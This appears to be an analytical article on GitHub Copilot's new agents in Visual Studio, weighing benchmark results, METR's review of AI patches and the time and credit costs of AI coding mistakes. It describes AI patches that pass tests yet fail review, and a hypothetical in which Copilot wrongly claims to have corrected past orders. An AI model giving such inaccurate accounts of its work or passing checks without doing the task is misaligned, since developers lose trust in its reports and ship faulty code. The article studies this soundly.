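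The Debugger agent helps when Copilot understands the request but misjudges the cause of a bug. According to GitHub, it starts from a written issue, reproduces the bug, sets up ways to record what happens inside the program, and suggests a repair based on what it observed. Running the program can rule out some of the causes that seem plausible from reading the code. The method works only if the agent can reproduce the bug, which may be impossible when the fault depends on a customer's data or equipment.

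Tests are more conclusive than a plan, but only for the cases they cover. The testing agent for .NET became generally available in February 2026 and accepts requests in ordinary language, according to *Visual Studio Weekly*, a developer's blog. An agent that writes tests by reading existing code can easily mistake a bug for intended behaviour. If asked to test the mistaken hotel code, it might well write a test that requires arrival reminders to go out three days ahead. The developer can guard against this by stating the expected results in the request.

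The Profiler and Modernize agents arrived in September 2025. According to GitHub, the Profiler finds the parts of a program that slow it down, suggests fixes and works through benchmarks with the developer. It can show that a change made the program faster, but the developer needs other tests to check that the program still gives the right results. Modernize upgrades projects to newer versions of .NET and moves them to Azure. Building the project on the new version would catch calls to removed features, but a program can build without errors and still behave differently.

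Since August, the Git agent has been able to review changes before a developer proposes them to colleagues. Its findings appear beside the code in the editor (GitHub, 2026). To have it summarize existing pull requests, the developer has to connect the MCP server of GitHub or Azure DevOps, whichever hosts the code. In the hotel example, the agent would review a tidy change to a reminder, with a matching test and email. Without information about the late payments, it would have no basis for flagging a problem.

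### Change Groups in large pull requests

A pull request is often the last chance to catch an error before the code joins the main program. One with 60 changed files is hard to review because the files usually appear as a list, and the reviewer has to work out which edits belong together. Change Groups, also new in November, sort a large pull request into smaller parts with summaries and guidance for the reviewer. Downie says the feature is meant to let reviewers see the structure before they open every file.

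Suppose the hotel's reminder change is part of a pull request that mostly improves the payment page. A group labelled "Arrival emails" would look out of place, and a reviewer who knew the purpose of the work might ask about it. But in a list of 60 files, the reviewer could easily miss `ArrivalReminder` between two payment files.

Grouping can also draw attention away from an error. If Copilot puts a changed password check in a group called "Code cleanup", a busy reviewer may skim it. Other errors arise only from how the code in different groups interacts. One part of the program might start sending prices in cents while another still reads them as dollars, and each group would look reasonable alone. Reviewers can use the groups to decide where to begin, but they still need to follow any value that passes from one group to another.

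### How developers supervise agents in practice

Studies of other products give some idea of how developers will use these controls. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent inside their development environment to work on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed it over whole, and so did those who responded to the agent's output and refined it. This suggests that steering and planning help, but the developers chose their own methods, so the more successful ones may have been more skilled or had easier issues.

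Experienced developers also seem to want this kind of control. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed 13 of them at work and surveyed another 99. The developers liked working with agents, but they planned and supervised the work because they cared about software quality. People who volunteer for such a study may supervise more carefully than most, and those being observed have an extra reason to check.

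Usage records avoid that problem, although they can't show whether a developer caught an error. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening occasionally. Part of the difference arises because a developer who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting.

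Remembered permissions will do less harm than they might if Visual Studio's users develop the same habits and the display of results and subagents shows them when to step in. None of the three studies tested that display or any of the other new controls in Visual Studio. Researchers could test the controls directly by giving developers tasks in which the agent starts on the wrong class, with the new controls available to only half of the developers. The researchers would record how soon each developer noticed and how many accepted the wrong change.

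## What AI mistakes cost in time and money

An error that a developer notices after Copilot's first edit may take a minute to fix, while one that reaches customers can take days to find and repair. Microsoft's test on 157 tasks detects only some kinds of error.

### Kinds of mistake

Suppose a web shop should take 10 percent off every order of $100 or more, but because of a bug, orders of exactly $100 don't get the discount. A developer asks Copilot to fix it. The benchmark has a test for an order of exactly $100, which fails before the fix, and a few older tests, which already pass.

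| Mistake | Example | Does a test like Microsoft's detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed task | An order of exactly $100 still gets no discount | Yes |
| Broken feature | The discount works, but the shop now also takes 10 percent off gift cards | Only if an older test covers gift cards |
| Wrong patch that passes the tests | The program rounds the total first, so an order of $99.60 gets the discount too | No |
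| Patch that is hard to maintain | Copilot adds a special rule for exactly $100 instead of correcting the general one, and the special rule stays behind when the shop raises the limit to $120 | No |
| Misleading explanation | The patch is right, but Copilot writes that it has also corrected past orders, which it hasn't | No |

The fall from 54 to 33 unresolved tasks combines failed repairs and broken features, and Abo Sheasha doesn't give separate figures. A developer who tries out a discount fix will notice immediately if the discount is still missing, but may never think to check whether customers can still buy a gift card. An upgrade that mainly prevented broken features would therefore be worth more than one that mainly prevented failed repairs.

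Misleading explanations matter most when an explanation is all the developer wanted, as with the question about where a program empties the shopping basket. A wrong answer adds no faulty code, but the developer may spend an hour searching the wrong file.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from a study by the research organization METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI patches for three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

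Maintainers can be strict and don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of these. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

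Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejections were for such functional errors, not for style. Such errors also occur outside ordinary software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who found that an AI agent's calculation had passed its numerical tests but was physically invalid.

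Suppose reviewers would also reject half of the patches that passed Microsoft's tests, for both versions of Copilot.

| Outcome of 157 tasks | Old chat | New chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 54 | 33 |
| Passes the tests, but a reviewer would reject it | 51.5 | 62 |
| Passes the tests, and a reviewer would accept it | 51.5 | 62 |

The new chat would still produce more acceptable patches, but the number of unacceptable ones would fall by only 10 percent, from 105.5 to 95, compared with 39 percent if we count test failures alone. The new chat would also produce more of the mistakes that tests can't detect, because more of its patches would pass the tests.

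The new chat would lose its lead in acceptable patches only if the share that reviewers accept fell from 50 percent to about 41.5 percent. This would happen if reviewers rejected every patch for the 21 additional tasks and still accepted half of the other 103, which could happen if the additional tasks were unusually hard. Acceptance and test scores do not always rise together. When METR compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model passed many more tests, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still didn't work properly. Later, the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Those comparisons were between models, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a change of harness.

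The figure of half may be too pessimistic for Copilot today. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback. A human contributor or a developer using Copilot would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the patches before review, while a company's reviewers might object to both.

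METR also checked whether the tests reject good patches. The maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a good patch for only one issue. If Microsoft's tests reject good patches as rarely, almost all of the 54 and 33 unresolved tasks were real failures. It is therefore fairly safe to infer fewer mistakes from more solved tasks, although the drop in mistakes is probably much smaller than 39 percent.

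### A simple model of the time saved

The time a developer spends on a task with Copilot has three parts, the last of which arises only when Copilot fails:

expected time = instructing + checking + (chance of failure × repair)

Instructing means writing the request and answering Copilot's questions. Checking means reading and testing the patch, and repair means correcting it or starting again. In Microsoft's test, the failure rate was 34.4 percent for the old chat and 21.0 percent for the new one. The times below are invented, including the 30 minutes for each repair.

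| Instructing and checking | Old chat | New chat | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 16.3 minutes | 4 minutes, or 20 percent |
| 30 minutes | 40.3 minutes | 36.3 minutes | 4 minutes, or 10 percent |

The saving is 4 minutes either way because a lower failure rate reduces only repair time. The developer still has to check every patch, since nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. A developer who gives Copilot six such tasks a day would save 24 minutes, or 5 percent of an eight-hour day.

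The model's estimate of the saving depends a good deal on the assumptions that the developer finds every failure immediately and that the tasks are as hard as Microsoft's.

| Assumption | Time saved per task |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's failure rates, and the developer finds every failure | 4.0 minutes |
| Half of the patches that pass the tests also need a 30-minute repair | 2.0 minutes |
| One failed patch in 5 slips past the developer and later costs 5 hours | 11.2 minutes |
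| One passing patch in 20 hides an error that slips past the developer and later costs 5 hours | 2.0 minutes |
| Harder tasks, with success rising by a fifth, from 30 to 36 percent | 1.8 minutes |
| Harder tasks, with failures falling by 39 percent, from 70 to 43 percent | 8.2 minutes |

Missed errors can raise or lower the value of the upgrade. A benchmark has tests for each bug, but a developer with a new bug usually has none, so a failed patch can look correct. If developers miss some of these failures, each one the new chat prevents saves more than 30 minutes. Hidden errors in passing patches lower the upgrade's value, because the new chat produces more passing patches. This assumes that developers introduce no hidden errors when they repair Copilot's failures. If their repairs contained hidden errors just as often, the saving would be 4 minutes again.

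For harder tasks, the savings depend on which of Microsoft's ratios still holds. "20 percent more tasks solved" and "39 percent fewer failures" describe the same test, but they lead to very different predictions for a developer whose tasks Copilot usually fails. Failures on harder tasks probably also take longer to repair. If each repair took two hours, the last two savings in the table would be four times as large.

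Developers may also respond to the upgrade by giving Copilot more work. Suppose that instructing Copilot and checking its work take 30 minutes, and that repairing a failed patch takes as long as writing the code by hand. The old chat then saves time only on tasks that would take more than about 46 minutes by hand. With the new chat, that threshold falls to 38 minutes, so a 40-minute task becomes worth handing over. A developer who gave Copilot 64 percent more tasks would face as many failures each week as before. The developer would get more work done but would spend no less time fixing AI mistakes, despite the reduction promised in the headline.

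### How long developers spend checking

The percentage saved depends heavily on how long checking takes. Windows Central states that developers often need as long to check AI code as to write it, but doesn't cite a study or give a figure. The statement makes more sense as a claim about a developer's whole week, with as many hours spent reading AI code as writing code, than as a claim about a single patch. If checking a patch took as long as writing the same code by hand, Copilot could never save time in the model above, because developers would also have to instruct it and repair its code.

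Surveys support the idea that checking has become a burden, but they mostly cover bottlenecks and confidence rather than time spent checking. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 45 percent of respondents named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that the survey included 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that each developer now opens at least 25 percent more pull requests than before AI tools. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

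The same survey found that 47 percent of respondents worked in organizations that rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. This saves people time on checking, but an agent that misunderstood the request may misunderstand it the same way when reviewing the code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in presenting review as a bottleneck.

Other surveys have similar sponsors. Sonar, which sells tools that check code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in October 2025. Its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* also describes checking as the new bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes research for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of bugs. That research found that the bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining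 code. Each company found a problem close to the one its products address, which doesn't make the findings false but is a reason to want measurements of time.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 percent to 26 percent in a year. AI tools improved during that year, so worse tools are unlikely to explain the drop. People may have stopped comparing their work with how they worked before AI, or the two surveys may have reached different groups. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, so Copilot's mistakes may take time from people other than those who save time by using it.

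A 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, comes closest to measuring the time and money spent fixing AI mistakes. VentureBeat (2025) reported that 66 percent of developers in the survey complained of AI answers that were almost right, and 45 percent said debugging AI code took more time than expected. These figures don't show how much more time it took, and the survey predates the current models and both of the harnesses that Microsoft compared.

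### Trials and records of developers' work

The best-known trial of AI's effect on developers' time is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers had expected AI to speed them up by at least 20 percent.

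*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found productivity gains. In a laboratory study, developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster with AI. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with AI completed 26 percent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most. An expert on a familiar project already knows where to make a change, so explaining the task to an AI and checking its answer can easily take longer than doing the work.

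METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the original group (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that could be done in two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

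Neither trial compared two harnesses, and the second one shows how difficult that would be. Its interval for the new developers spans 24 percentage points, so a trial of that size could easily miss a real 10 percent saving from the Visual Studio upgrade.

A study of Microsoft's own staff is more relevant to the upgrade because it covers the Copilot CLI, which runs on the harness that Visual Studio has now adopted. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up the Copilot CLI or Claude Code merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had Copilot in their editors, including agent mode, so this gain was in addition to any from those older tools.

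Merged pull requests are better evidence of useful work than a benchmark score, since colleagues normally review them before merging. But the engineers chose whether to use the tools, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't correct for. If they worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 24 percent more pull requests would mean 19 percent less time on each. But agents also make it easy to split work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without saving any time. Someone also had to review the additional pull requests.

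Gains from AI also seem to be smaller for finished products than for code. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the individual changes that developers save. Developers may use some of the time that AI saves in writing code to check it, combine it with other code and prepare a release.

Developers' own estimates are much higher than these measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. Doing a task three times as fast may gain people little if they would otherwise have skipped it. METR also notes that developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time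 by 40 percentage points on average.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff, using an AI model to estimate how long the successful work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent, depending on the person. The method counts time spent on failed attempts but gives no credit for them, so it includes part of the time lost to mistakes. METR still treats the results as a rough upper limit. In one sample of eight pull requests, people wouldn't have done about half of the estimated work without AI.

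Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, but each study typically used only five. If a tool increases the number of pull requests but leaves reviewers with less time, a study that counts only pull requests would report a success.

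### Credits and the cost of a solved task

Mistakes also cost money, because Copilot's billing depends on how much people use it. GitHub measures token-based usage in AI credits. A task tends to use more credits if the harness sends longer prompts, caches less or calls the model more often. More expensive models also use up credits faster.

According to GitHub, Visual Studio has a usage window that warns developers when they approach their limit, when they reach it and when charges beyond it begin. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Insiders release notes* add that developers can choose how early the first warning appears. In Microsoft's example of the new chat's cost display, explaining where an online shop's code empties customers' baskets used 9.0 credits. A bug fix that needed several edits and test runs would presumably cost more.

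A failed attempt uses credits too, so the price of a single attempt can mislead. A better measure is:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ resolution rate

With the resolution rates from Microsoft's test and invented costs per attempt, this gives:

| Credits per attempt | Credits per solved task, old chat | Credits per solved task, new chat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76 | 63 |
| 60 | 91 | 76 |
| 70 | 107 | 89 |

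An attempt with the new chat could cost up to 20 percent more than one with the old chat (124 ÷ 103) without making each solved task more expensive. For example, if the old chat used 50 credits per attempt and the new one used 60, both would cost 76 credits per solved task.

Paying more than that could still make sense. Suppose the new chat used 70 credits per attempt and the old one 50. Over 157 tasks, the new chat would use 3,140 more credits and solve 21 more tasks, or about 150 credits for each additional solution. Assuming a credit costs one cent and a developer's time costs $60 an hour, the company would pay $1.50 to avoid a 30-minute repair that would cost $30. Even a large increase in credits could be worthwhile if the additional solutions were sound. If reviewers rejected half of them, each acceptable one would cost $3, plus the time to find and repair the others.

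Abo Sheasha's results for the 157 tasks don't include the cost of either version. In Microsoft's comparison of harnesses in Copilot Studio, the shared harness made nearly twice as many model calls but processed its input more cheaply, so the total bill could rise or fall. Copilot's code review feature may be a closer parallel. When GitHub moved it to the shared harness's file tools and adjusted its instructions, the cost of a review fell by about 20 percent. But reviewing code is a different job from fixing it, and some of the saving came from the new instructions.

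Four smaller changes to the shared harness, including the removal of line numbers, each lowered costs by 2.3 to 5.5 percent in GitHub's experiments with users. If the effects multiplied, the total saving would be about 13 percent, but GitHub warns that they may not simply add up. These figures compare newer and older versions of the shared harness, so they don't show whether the shared harness costs less than Visual Studio's old one. One change to the instructions for file tools had worked well in code review but raised costs in the Copilot CLI, and GitHub dropped it there.

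A team can get a more useful figure by dividing the credits it uses in a month by the number of patches it keeps. If 30 requests use 40 credits each and the team keeps 20 of the patches, each kept patch costs 60 credits. Counting only patches that pass review, rather than all those that pass the tests, accounts for some of the mistakes that Microsoft's benchmark can't detect. The team would also need to record the time it spends checking and repairing patches, since at the prices assumed above, one minute of a developer's time costs as much as 100 credits.
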